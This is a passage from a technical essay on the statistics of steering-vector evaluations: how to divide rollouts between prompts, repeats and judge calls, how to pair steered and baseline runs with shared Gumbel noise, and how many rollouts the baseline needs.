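The two papers are harder to reconcile on rephrasing. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, well above the figure for bootstrap resampling. But they didn't paraphrase the verb task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared circuits for individual inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found that circuits depended on the template in two other tasks, so the choice of task can't fully explain the difference. It makes sense for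 a pilot to include several templates and check whether the effect differs between them.

### Why benchmarks give conflicting answers

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the sources of error on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, while the wording of the instructions accounted for 2.7%.

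He then compared ways of dividing the same number of model calls. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on the estimated variances. The usual approach of one call per question did well until all 200 available questions had been used. The variance-based plan also varied the wording and, at larger budgets, had roughly half the error of the usual approach. A team that can still write new questions is unlikely to gain as much from reallocation.

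By contrast, on AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses language models as judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Adding questions would have done little to reduce the variance from the choice of judge. A steering team that relies on a judge can't assume that its variance will be divided as it was on MMLU.

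Wang's findings seem to contradict the MMLU result. When Wang compared two models on the same questions, the noise from sampling answers was usually larger than the variation between questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. For two versions of one model during training, tested on software tasks, it was about a sixth of the standard error from sampling.

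Much of the disagreement arises because the two researchers calculated different things. Messing's percentages describe the error left in a final average after eight repeats in each condition, and averaging over those repeats removes most of the sampling noise. Wang compares the noise in single answers. Messing also studies scores, while Wang studies differences between models, where the shared difficulty of the questions largely cancels out.

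A steered model and its baseline are very closely related, so Wang's comparison is closer to a steering sweep. The invented pilot fits that pattern. One steered and one baseline rollout together have a variance of 0.30 within prompts, compared with 0.04 between prompts, so the first few repeats are well worth running.

The balance also depends on temperature, which controls how random the model's sampling is. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what code does, Wang found that most of the variation came from differences between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from sampling noise at 0.8, although the total was similar. The pilot should therefore use the same temperature as the main sweep.

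### How uncertain the estimates are

A variance estimated from 40 prompts is imprecise. *A statistical note on extending Christensen's limits of agreement with the mean* (2025) gives the standard approximation that a mean square has a standard error of √(2/ν) times its expected value, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The differences on 40 prompts have 39 degrees of freedom, so the variance of 0.115 has a standard error of about 0.026. Correcting for rollout noise adds a little uncertainty, so the between-prompt variance has a standard error of about 0.027. For a single cell, the 95% interval around the between-prompt variance of 0.04 runs from −0.01 to 0.09.

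A variance can't be negative, but its estimate can be when rollout noise happens to be larger than usual. The common practice, which *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* follows, is to replace negative estimates with zero. In a steering pilot, a zero estimate for the variance between prompts doesn't show that all prompts respond alike. A team that planned with that zero would conclude that a few prompts with many repeats are as good as many prompts.

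Averaging the six cells lowers the standard error only to around 0.02, because all six comparisons share the same baseline rollouts and prompts. The reduction would be even smaller if the interventions tended to affect the same prompts across cells.

The within-prompt variances are easier to estimate. With four yes-or-no outcomes, the estimated variance for one prompt can only be 0, 0.25 or 0.33, so it is very imprecise. The average over 40 prompts is much more useful. For the baseline, it is 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.02. In simulations, Wang's estimators were typically off by less than 25% with 100 questions and less than 13% with 400. The between-question variance of a difference was the hardest to estimate because it tends to be the smallest.

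A pilot gives a much less precise estimate of the variation from a source when it includes only three or four examples of that source. Kishore's estimate of how much the three models differ in severity is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A team that tries three judges can learn whether those three disagree, but not much about how a fourth would compare.

Faulty runs can distort the results even more. One of Messing's wordings for MMLU, which he excluded, left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. The team should read some responses from every condition before calculating anything.

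If the between-prompt variance could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.08, the standard error for 40 prompts and 10 rollouts could range from 0.028 to 0.052. The planned design probably misses the target of 0.036, but the pilot doesn't prove it. The team can still use 0.04 as its best guess of the variance when choosing the number of rollouts per prompt, and check whether 0.02 or 0.08 would lead to a very different choice.

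## Dividing rollouts between new prompts, repeats and judge calls

In the invented pilot, the estimated between-prompt variance of the effect was 0.04, and the within-prompt variance of one steered and one baseline rollout together was 0.30. With these variances, the planned 40 prompts with 10 rollouts each give a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, but the team wants 3.6. The team could reach that target by running more rollouts or by spreading the same 400 rollouts per condition over more prompts.

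### The same rollouts on more prompts

Suppose the team runs P prompts with R rollouts each, both in a steered cell and in the baseline. On any one prompt, the difference it measures departs from the average effect because the prompt's own effect isn't average (variance 0.04) and because the two shares of "yes" are noisy (variance 0.30/R). These deviations are independent, so their variances add up. Averaging over P independently chosen prompts then divides the total by P:

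standard error² = (between-prompt variance + summed within-prompt variance / R) / P

Miller gives the same formula for one model's score on a benchmark. If the team keeps P × R at 400, the right-hand side becomes 0.04/P + 0.30/400. Adding prompts shrinks the first term, which comes from differences between prompts. The second term, which comes from noise within prompts, stays the same however the team splits its rollouts.

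| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Squared error from differences between prompts | Squared error from noise within prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 10 | 0.00100 | 0.00075 | 4.2 points |
| 100 × 4 | 0.00040 | 0.00075 | 3.4 points |
| 200 × 2 | 0.00020 | 0.00075 | 3.1 points |
| 400 × 1 | 0.00010 | 0.00075 | 2.9 points |

Going from 40 prompts to 100 brings most of the gain and is enough to meet the target. Further improvement is slow because the noise in 400 rollouts would leave 2.7 points of error even with unlimited prompts. Still, a team that used 10 rollouts per prompt would need about 820 rollouts per condition, roughly twice the 400, to reach 2.9 points.

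The pilot left the between-prompt variance uncertain, but that doesn't change the advice. If the true value is 0.02, moving from 40 × 10 to 400 × 1 lowers the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.8. If it is 0.08, the standard error falls from 5.2 to 3.1. The design with many prompts is better in both cases, and its precision depends much less on the between-prompt variance.

### What a new prompt costs

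The table leaves out the work of preparing prompts. Somebody has to write each one, check that the user in it is wrong, and perhaps give the judge a reference answer.

Suppose a new prompt costs as much as k rollout pairs, where a pair is one steered and one baseline rollout. Each prompt with R repeats then costs k + R pairs, so a fixed budget buys fewer prompts as R grows. For a given budget, the squared standard error is proportional to

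(0.04 + 0.30/R) × (k + R) = 0.04k + 0.30 + 0.04R + 0.30k/R

Only the last two terms depend on R. One grows with R and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal. That gives

best R = √(prompt cost / cost of a rollout pair × within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance)

If a prompt costs 30 pairs, the best R for a single comparison is √(30 × 7.5) = 15. In the sweep, however, 60 cells use the same prompts. Each cell bears a sixtieth of the cost, or half a pair, and the best R falls to √(0.5 × 7.5), which is about 2. (The cells also share the baseline, so an extra repeat costs each cell little more than half a pair. Allowing for that raises the best R to almost 3.)

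Clinical researchers use the same formula, with patients in place of prompts. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A'Hern, 2021) gives an example in which recruiting a patient costs 60 and taking a measurement costs 10. For the same precision, the study costs 12,180 with one measurement per patient, 8,640 with three and 8,400 with four. Getting the number of measurements slightly wrong therefore matters very little. The same is true of repeats in the sweep, where two give about 2% more variance than three for the same total compute, although ten give 38% more.

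The total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a team with twice the budget should use twice as many prompts and keep the number of repeats per prompt the same. Mathiassen and Bolin (2011), in *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment*, derive this for studies that measure workers' exposure on one or more days. In 135 of the 225 combinations of costs and variances they examined, the best plan was to measure each person only once. Repeats were worthwhile mainly when people were expensive to recruit and differed little from one another.

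They also considered the case where each new person costs more than the last. In one combination, the best plan went from 13 people measured nine times each to six people measured 17 times each. New prompts may similarly get harder to write once the writer has used up the obvious ideas.

We can compare plans for the whole sweep by counting the writing of each prompt as 60 rollouts. The original plan has 24,000 steered rollouts, 400 baseline rollouts and 40 prompts, for a total equivalent to 26,800 rollouts. Using 110 prompts with three rollouts each would keep the same total and reduce the standard error from 4.2 points to 3.6.

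### Prompts built from one template

The easiest way to get more prompts is to use templates. The team could write one message in which a user gives the wrong date for a battle, then fill in ten different battles. But steering will probably have similar effects on all ten versions, so the team would learn less from them than from ten unrelated prompts.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If m prompts share a template and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by the factor

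design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

A'Hern derives this from the case of two measurements. If each has variance s², their average has variance s²/4 + s²/4 + 2ρs²/4, which is (s²/2)(1 + ρ). The design effect is 1 when ρ = 0, so no precision is lost. It rises to m when ρ = 1, because all the versions give the same result and m prompts provide no more information than one.

Repeats of a single prompt also form such a group. In the invented example, the differences from two rollout pairs on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.04/0.34, or about 0.12. Ten repeats therefore have a design effect of 2.06, so the squared standard error of the 40 × 10 design is 2.06 times that of the 400 × 1 design.

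Suppose the team runs 400 prompts once each, but makes them from 40 templates with ten versions each. If half of the between-prompt variance lies between templates, the standard error is 3.6 points instead of 2.9. If all of it does, the standard error is 4.2 points, the same as running 40 prompts ten times each.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how large the loss can be on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates. A small maths model answered each problem 64 times. Qiu then drew many samples of 100 problems, with 16 of the answers to each, and calculated the standard deviation of the average score across samples. It was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.6 with 20 and 9.2 with 10. Confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent didn't widen as the number of templates fell,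 so with 10 templates only 51% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score.

In Qiu's pilot data, the correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, so extra problems per template added very little. With 20 templates, going from five problems per template to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The simple formula still underestimated the loss of precision. With ten versions per template and a correlation of 0.74, it predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large as with 100 separate templates, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The 100-template samples included a large share of the available templates, which made them more precise than the formula assumes. After Qiu corrected for the limited pool, the predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured one 3.52. A steering team needs the same correction if it samples a large share of a small prompt collection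 to describe the whole collection.

Other groupings matter less. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the correlation within repositories was only 0.037 in the pilot, but drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation by 25%. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

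All these correlations are for scores, but a steering team should calculate the correlation from the steered-minus-baseline differences, because difficulty that a template has in both conditions cancels out. This correlation could be much lower than 0.74, but there seems to be little data on it, so it's worth checking in the pilot.

The pilot needs several prompts from each of many templates. In Qiu's pilot, predictions of the ratio ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high with six original questions, and from about 12% too low to 16% too high with 15 to 24. Qiu recommends at least 15. For SWE-bench, the published results of three earlier systems predicted the typical ratio almost as well as those of ten.

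Such a pilot is worth running only if the team will use its estimate many times, as in a sweep over 60 cells. The pilot for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, while a single evaluation took 1,600.

*Position* (2025) recommends using a small number of wordings for each question, at least three, to estimate how much the wording matters. It recommends using the rest of the budget for new questions and advises against sampling repeated answers to each wording.

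### When repeats are still needed

Sometimes a team can't get more prompts, for example when it studies a fixed benchmark or a few real incidents. If the invented team had only 40 prompts, going from 10 rollouts each to 30 would lower the standard error from 4.2 points to 3.5, and no number of repeats would bring it below 3.2. Miller gives an example with yes-or-no scores in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but adding more can never cut it by more than two thirds.

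The gains are larger when the things being compared respond to questions similarly. Wang looked at HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, two typical models had to differ by about 8 percentage points for the difference to be significant, even when compared problem by problem. Averaging over repeated answers reduced that to 2–4 points.

Rare behaviours can also call for repeats, depending on why they are rare. Suppose steering raises a behaviour from 0.2% of rollouts to 1.2%. If the increase is similarly small on most prompts, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between prompts, the within-prompt variance is nearly 140 times the between-prompt variance, and the best R in the 60-cell sweep is about 12. If steering instead raises the rate from zero to 50% on one prompt in 50 and does nothing on the others, the average effect is still one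 percentage point, but the two variances are about equal. The team should then run each prompt once and look for more prompts.

Claims about individual prompts need repeats. With 10 rollouts per condition, the standard error of the effect on one prompt is 17 points, and reducing it to 3.6 would take more than 230 rollouts per condition. One or two rollouts per prompt are therefore too few to identify the prompts on which steering backfires. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which each response needs its own accurate score, so it minimises the largest error over all the responses and divides the judge calls according to how noisy each response's scores are.

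Repeats also help with measures that aren't simple averages. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) distinguishes linear noise, which stays the same at a fixed total number of calls, from quadratic noise, which falls as the repeats per item increase. The pilot ran four rollouts per prompt because the between-prompt variance is based on squares.

### Repeating only some of the prompts

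A design with one rollout per prompt has an awkward feature. It may give an accurate average without showing how accurate it is.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) study this problem for a fixed set of tasks in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. They used five recorded runs of each of 880 LiveCodeBench programming tasks to test how well a smaller sample could recover the average over all 4,400 results. If the five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact average. But someone who sees only one run per task can't know whether the others agree with it, so an interval that is valid for any possible set of results must stay wide.

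They solve this by repeating a random subset of tasks. With a budget of 1,100 runs, they ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. Rare disagreement between the paired runs justifies a narrower interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this design gave narrower 95% intervals on average than choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 results at random. The median reduction was 30.6% with 220 repeats, 3.4% with 15 and 32.7% with 440, so repeating more than a quarter of the tasks added little.

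The method rarely produced narrower intervals when a run consisted of many steps. It did so in 6 of 144 comparisons on agent tasks with up to two episodes per run, and in 27 of 528 where a run could take up to 1,000 responses.

Cheng and colleagues estimate the average over a fixed set of tasks, whereas the steering team wants to know about similar prompts in general. The team can therefore calculate a valid standard error without repeats, because the spread among 400 single-rollout differences already includes both the variation between prompts and the noise within them.

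The team still can't tell the two sources apart, so it wouldn't know whether steering has a modest effect on most prompts or a strong one on a few. Repeating a random subset of prompts would help, with little loss of precision. For example, the team could run 320 prompts once and a random 80 of them a second time, which still makes 400 rollouts per condition. The standard error would be 3.1 points instead of 2.9.

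### Judge calls as a third level

So far each rollout has had one verdict. If the judge scores every rollout J times, the formula gets a third term:

standard error² = between-prompt variance / P + rollout noise / (P × R) + judge noise / (P × R × J)

Extra verdicts reduce only the last term, extra rollouts reduce the last two, and new prompts reduce all three.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested a formula of this form on models that search the web and answer from the documents they find. They compared planning all the search queries in advance with planning each one after seeing earlier results. Their levels were questions, trajectories (complete searches for one question) and reads (answers generated from the same documents). A read isn't a verdict, but it has the same place in the design, as a repeat at the lowest level. They tried three designs that each used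 about 34 million tokens:

| Questions | Trajectories per question | Reads per trajectory | Standard error (points of answer score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Using more questions was clearly better at equal tokens. When the designs were compared on money, the one with 446 questions had no reliable advantage over the one with five reads, even if searches were free, and it needed about two and a half times as many search requests. A team should therefore compare designs by the resource it is shortest of.

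The experiment also shows that a pilot with two repeats can be unreliable. On the same 48 questions, raising the number of trajectories per question from two to five cut the estimated share of variance due to questions from 69.5% to 31.6%.

Lowering the temperature to zero cut the rate at which answers to the same documents disagreed from 14.3% to 3.4%, but it hardly changed the standard error of the comparison, so it was no substitute for a better design. Miller warns that a lower temperature can even increase the variation between questions, because a model that was right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another may become always right on the first and always wrong on the second.

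The best number of verdicts per rollout follows from the same reasoning as the best number of repeats:

best J = √(rollout cost / verdict cost × judge noise / rollout noise)

Suppose two verdicts on the same response differ 6% of the time, as in the earlier example. Judge noise then accounts for 0.06 of the 0.30 for a rollout pair, and the rollouts themselves account for the other 0.24. If generating a response takes eight times as much compute as judging it, the best J is √(8 × 0.06/0.24), or about 1.4. One verdict is enough, and the case for one is even stronger if the judge reasons at length and takes as much compute as the response. Ning and colleagues similarly found that using one read gave at most 9.9% more variance than using the best number of reads, although the estimates for the larger of their two models were very uncertain.

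### One judge or several

Repeated verdicts from one judge average out its random noise but not its biases. Uniform leniency cancels when the team subtracts the baseline, but a bias toward the kind of text that steering produces remains in the measured effect. This bias varies between judges.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this kind of disagreement with 350,000 judgments of language models. The measure of reliability was the share of variance in the scores that reflects real differences between models. With a single judge, it approaches a ceiling as the number of questions grows:

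ceiling = variance between models / (variance between models + variance of model-by-judge disagreement)

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the ceiling was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges, some of them weak or old, and 0.80 with the six current ones. With MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges on 30 questions were as reliable as one judge on 77.

When judges compared two responses directly instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986 and was much less of a problem. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so a team that uses such comparisons has to run each comparison in both orders.

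Suppose the steering team's measured effect varies between judges with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one judge and 400 prompts, the standard error rises from 2.9 points to 3.5, and adding prompts can't bring it below 2 points. A second judge would lower the standard error at 400 prompts to 3.2.

Using several judges doesn't have to take more judge calls. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, rotate the judges so that each response gets one verdict and each judge scores the same number of responses. They ranked five models on MT-Bench with five verdicts per question. With a single judge, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of resamples. Rotating the judges reduced that to 20%, while having all five score the same response gave 27%.

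That last comparison is a little unfair because it counts verdicts but ignores the compute used for generation. Rotation used five responses where the other method used one. But the steering team already plans one verdict per rollout, so it can rotate judges without generating anything more. It should give both rollouts of a pair to the same judge, so that the judge's general leniency still cancels out.

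Adding more judges, wordings and repeats also has diminishing returns. For the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many judge calls. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many calls as the original design.

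Before running any repeats, the team should check that each one will produce a new response. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed calls to the judges cached their responses, and 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned an exact copy of an earlier verdict. These copies made the judges look perfectly consistent until Anand compared the response identifiers.

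## Comparing steered and unsteered runs on the same prompts and random numbers

The standard errors so far apply when the team runs the same prompts with and without steering. Using separate sets of prompts for the baseline and each cell would also be valid but less precise. The team can gain further precision by also using the same random numbers to sample tokens in both runs.

### The same prompts in every cell

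In the invented example, the agreement rate has a variance between prompts of 0.04 in the baseline and 0.0475 in the steered cell. If the two use separate prompts, these variances add up to 0.0875. A baseline set that happens to contain many tempting false claims then makes the effect look too small, with no matching change in the steered set to offset the error.

With the same prompts, a tempting claim tends to raise both rates, so much of the rise cancels when the team subtracts one from the other:

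variance of the effect between prompts = 0.04 + 0.0475 − 2 × covariance = 0.04

The covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. Here it is about 0.024, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. How much precision this gains depends on the design:

| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Standard error with separate prompts | Standard error with the same prompts |
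|---|---|---|
| 40 × 10 | 5.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 400 × 1 | 3.1 points | 2.9 points |

The subtraction removes 0.0475 of variance, but averaging over prompts would have divided that amount by the number of prompts anyway. After that division, it accounts for 40% of the squared error with 40 prompts but only 12% with 400, because most of the remaining error then comes from noise within prompts, which using the same prompts doesn't reduce.

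Sharing prompts across cells still makes sense with 400 prompts and one rollout per prompt, because using separate prompts for 60 cells and a baseline would require 24,400 prompts. Sharing them also makes comparisons between two steered cells more precise.

Sharing prompts doesn't always improve precision. If a strong vector made the model agree equally often on every prompt, the covariance would be zero and sharing would gain nothing. If a vector raised agreement most on the prompts where the model normally disagrees, the covariance could be negative, and separate prompts would then give a smaller error. Negative covariance seems likely to be rare, but a pilot would reveal it.

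Because the runs are paired by prompt, the team should calculate the difference between the steered and unsteered rates for each prompt and take the standard error from the spread of those differences. If it treats the two rates as independent, it will report a standard error of 5.4 points for the 40 × 10 design instead of the correct 4.2.

### Replaying the same noise

Two runs on the same prompt also differ by chance, because the software samples each token from the model's probabilities. If the steered run begins with "You're right" and the unsteered run with "Actually", the team can't tell how much of the difference comes from the vector.

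Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, reduce this problem for comparisons between models by giving both models the same random numbers. They use the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that separates the model's probabilities from the randomness. For a steering experiment it works as follows:

1. For every token position and every item in the vocabulary, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and convert it to Gumbel noise, g = −ln(−ln u).
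2. In the unsteered run, add the noise for the current position to the log-probabilities of the vocabulary items and choose the item with the largest sum.
3. In the steered run on the same prompt, reuse the same noise at the same positions, but add it to the steered model's log-probabilities.

With Gumbel noise, step 2 selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. Using the same noise in both runs changes how their responses are paired but leaves each run's distribution of responses unchanged, so the average effect stays the same.

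Suppose the answer is a single token, "Yes" to agree with the user or "No" to disagree. On one prompt, the probability of "Yes" is 0.20 without steering and 0.35 with it. The random numbers are 0.74 for "Yes" and 0.477 for "No", which give noise of 1.20 and 0.30.

| Token | Noise | Unsteered log-probability | Unsteered sum | Steered log-probability | Steered sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.20 | −1.61 | −0.41 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
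| No | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.13 |

The unsteered model answers "No" and the steered model answers "Yes". Without steering, "Yes" wins only if its noise exceeds the noise for "No" by more than 1.39. With steering, 0.62 is enough. Here the gap is 0.90, which lies between the two thresholds. Any gap that produces a "Yes" without steering also produces one with steering, so the steered model can never answer "No" where the unsteered one answers "Yes":

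| Outcome | Probability with shared noise | Probability with separate noise |
|---|---|---|
| Both "Yes" | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Only the steered run "Yes" | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Only the unsteered run "Yes" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Both "No" | 0.65 | 0.52 |

In both columns, the steered run says "Yes" 0.15 more often. With separate noise, however, that average comes from many differences in both directions that partly cancel. Corvelo Benz and colleagues express the saving as an identity, which for a single prompt is

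variance of the difference with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of the paired outcomes

The covariance here is the probability that both runs output "Yes" minus the product of their "Yes" rates, 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13. By the identity, the variance of the difference with independent noise (0.3875) equals the variance with shared noise (0.1275) plus twice the covariance (0.26), so sharing noise removes about two thirds of the variance.

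A real vocabulary has many more than two items. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derive the probability that both runs choose item i:

1 / (1 + Σ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ))

Here p and q are the probabilities in the two runs, and the sum covers every other item j. Suppose steering changes the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Well" from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Adding the formula's results for the three tokens gives an 84.6% chance that both runs choose the same one, compared with 34.5% with separate noise. The best possible pairing would reach 85%. The gap can be larger for other distributions, but Lorberbom and colleagues prove that the best pairing never matches more than twice as often as shared Gumbel noise.

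### Setting it up

Sharing random numbers between the steered and unsteered runs adds no generation compute. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, PyTorch's standard sampler already uses the Gumbel-max method, so an efficient implementation only needs to run both with the same seed. The seed also reproduces the noise, so there is no need to store it.

Using a single seed for the whole sweep could easily go wrong. If the software generates many responses together and one ends early, the later ones may receive different random numbers. It is safer to give each combination of prompt and repeat its own seed and use that seed in every cell. Repeats of a prompt that share a seed will be copies of each other. A simple check is to run the steering code at strength zero, which should reproduce the baseline responses word for word.

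Common sampling settings work with shared random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explains that a rule such as top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens, can be applied before the noise. The software gives every other token a very low score, then adds the noise.

They also show how to pair new runs with old text whose noise nobody recorded. Using the model's probabilities at each position, their algorithm samples from the noise that would have produced that text. A team that already has unsteered rollouts could reuse this noise in its steered runs. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use recovered noise to write improved versions of student essays, and they multiply the noise by an adjustable factor to control how close the new versions stay to the originals. A steering team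 should leave that factor at 1, because any other value changes the steered model's distribution and so biases the estimated effect.

### How much it saves

The one-token example is too favourable. A team with a one-token outcome could read the probabilities directly and wouldn't need to sample. For longer responses, suppose the paired outcomes on the same prompt have an assumed correlation of 0.3. With within-prompt variances of 0.12 and 0.18, their covariance is 0.3 × √(0.12 × 0.18), or 0.044, so the within-prompt variance of their difference falls from 0.30 to 0.21. With 400 prompts and one rollout each, the standard error falls from 2.9 points to 2.5. With 40 prompts and 10 rollouts each, it falls only from 4.2 to 3.9, because differences between prompts matter more.

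Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how many fewer samples are needed when models share random numbers. They used six Llama models, three of them compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the main experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, ten times per question with different seeds. To compare the 1-billion and 3-billion models on college computer science, they treated the difference measured from 1,000 samples as the true value and checked how close smaller samples came to it. Sharing random numbers reduced the samples needed for a typical error of about 3.4 points by 40%, and by up to 75% for more similar pairs. On school maths and programming problems, it still helped with closely related models, such as the 8-billion model and its 8-bit version, but made no difference for some less similar pairs.

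Steering differs from swapping models, but a weakly steered model should be very similar to the unsteered one. Using the same prompts and random numbers would then save the most compute in cells with small effects, where a team most needs precision.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, ran an experiment closer to a steering sweep, because their models wrote open-ended answers of up to 768 tokens. They compared a small Qwen model with versions of itself after 10, 50 and 250 steps of further training. Each model answered 128 prompts 16 times, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. Shared noise reduced the standard error to between 0.83 and 0.88 times what it was with independent sampling. Independent sampling would need about 30% to 45% more answers to achieve the same reduction. If the paired scores had equal variances, the correlation between them would be about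 0.23 to 0.32, so the assumed 0.3 is plausible but near the top of the range.

These standard errors leave out noise from the choice of prompts and from random variation in the judge. Training also changed the average score by only about a third of a point, and a strong steering vector may well change responses more than that. You can measure the correlation in the pilot without extra compute if the four rollouts per prompt use the same four seeds in each condition.

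Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that reuses whole answers. It keeps the original model's answer as the updated model's answer with a probability that depends on how likely each model was to write it. If it rejects the answer, it draws a replacement in a way that preserves the updated model's distribution. This reduced the standard error further, to between 0.72 and 0.77 times the independent value, but raised generation spending by about 45%. The extra spending was worthwhile because identical answers need no judging when only the difference matters. When they recalculated the costs with judging at a quarter of its price, shared noise was the cheapest option at 16 answers per prompt. Shared noise is probably also the better choice for a steering team that spends most of its budget on generation.

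### When the texts diverge

Shared noise helps most while both runs have produced the same text. Once they choose different tokens, the model is continuing two different texts, and the noise at the next position may favour a word that fits one but not the other. If runs that still matched had a 99% chance of choosing the same next token, fewer than one pair in 100 would still match after 500 tokens.

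Ravfogel and colleagues saw this happen with several kinds of intervention, including steering. One intervention edited a model's weights so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. With the same noise, the original model wrote that the museum was founded in Paris in 1308, while the edited model wrote that it was founded in Rome in 1108 and credited a pope. Small differences in token choice accumulated quickly, even though the edit targeted a single fact.

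The outcomes can remain correlated after the texts diverge. In the sycophancy example, the first few words may determine whether the model agrees with the user, so later differences between the explanations would hardly affect the outcome. A judge's score for the quality of a long argument probably depends on much of the later text, so the scores of paired runs could be much less correlated.

With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so there are no random numbers to share between steered and unsteered runs, and repeating a run gives the same response. Using the same prompts for both still helps.

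### An outcome that depends on the pairing

Shared noise leaves a difference between two average scores unchanged, but it can change the result when a judge compares responses head to head. In the one-token example, the steered run beats the unsteered one at agreeing with the user in 28% of pairs with separate noise and 15% with shared noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that such changes can affect rankings. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model and its compressed 8-bit version tied for first place with separate noise, but the uncompressed model ranked first alone when the noise was shared.

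In that example, wins minus losses is still 15 points either way, because each response has a fixed score. Zhang and colleagues show that wins minus losses can change with the pairing when a judge's preferences are cyclic. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and both models produce the three responses equally often. The first model then wins every comparison under one pairing and loses every comparison under the reverse pairing. A team that uses head-to-head judging therefore has to state how it paired the responses. Scoring each response separately avoids the problem.

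### How many rollouts the baseline deserves

The baseline should get more rollouts than a single steered cell, because noise in the baseline affects all 60 estimated effects, while noise in a steered cell affects only one. The original plan gives them the same number.

Suppose there are K steered cells with n rollouts each and a baseline with n₀, all on the same prompts. If s and s₀ are the standard deviations of single rollouts within prompts, rollout noise contributes this much to the squared error of each effect:

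s²/n + s₀²/n₀

Taking one rollout from every cell frees K rollouts for the baseline. The first term then rises by about s²/n², and the second falls by about K × s₀²/n₀². The move is worthwhile until the two changes are equal, which happens when

n₀/n = √K × s₀/s

In the example, this is √60 × √(0.12/0.18), or about 6.3. In the 400 × 1 design, the team would run each prompt about six times without steering and once in each steered cell. The extra 2,000 rollouts increase the total by 8% and reduce the standard error of each effect from 2.9 points to 2.4. Using the same 2,000 rollouts to run about 33 more prompts in every condition would reduce the standard error only to 2.8.

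The team can also keep the total unchanged by using 368 prompts instead of 400, with six baseline rollouts per prompt. The standard error is then 2.6 points.

Sharing noise helps less when each prompt has more baseline rollouts. With six baseline rollouts and one steered rollout per prompt, only one of the six can have the same noise as the steered rollout. At a correlation of 0.3, sharing noise reduces the standard error by about 3%, compared with 14% when each prompt has one baseline rollout. Using the matched rollout to adjust the estimate statistically roughly doubles the 3% reduction.

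The right size for the baseline depends on how many effects are measured against it. With four steered cells, the ratio is 1.6. A team that only wants to know which cell has the highest rate doesn't need a baseline, because subtracting the same number from every cell doesn't change their order.

### Errors that all the cells share

With one baseline rollout for each of 400 prompts, rollout noise gives the baseline rate a standard error of 1.7 points. If the baseline rate is 1.7 points too low by chance, that error adds 1.7 points to all 60 estimated effects. A map of the sweep could then show a small positive effect at nearly every layer and strength, and readers could mistake this shared error for broad confirmation.

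The correlation between the errors of two effects is the share of their variance that comes from the common baseline. For rollout noise, this is

(s₀²/n₀) / (s²/n + s₀²/n₀)

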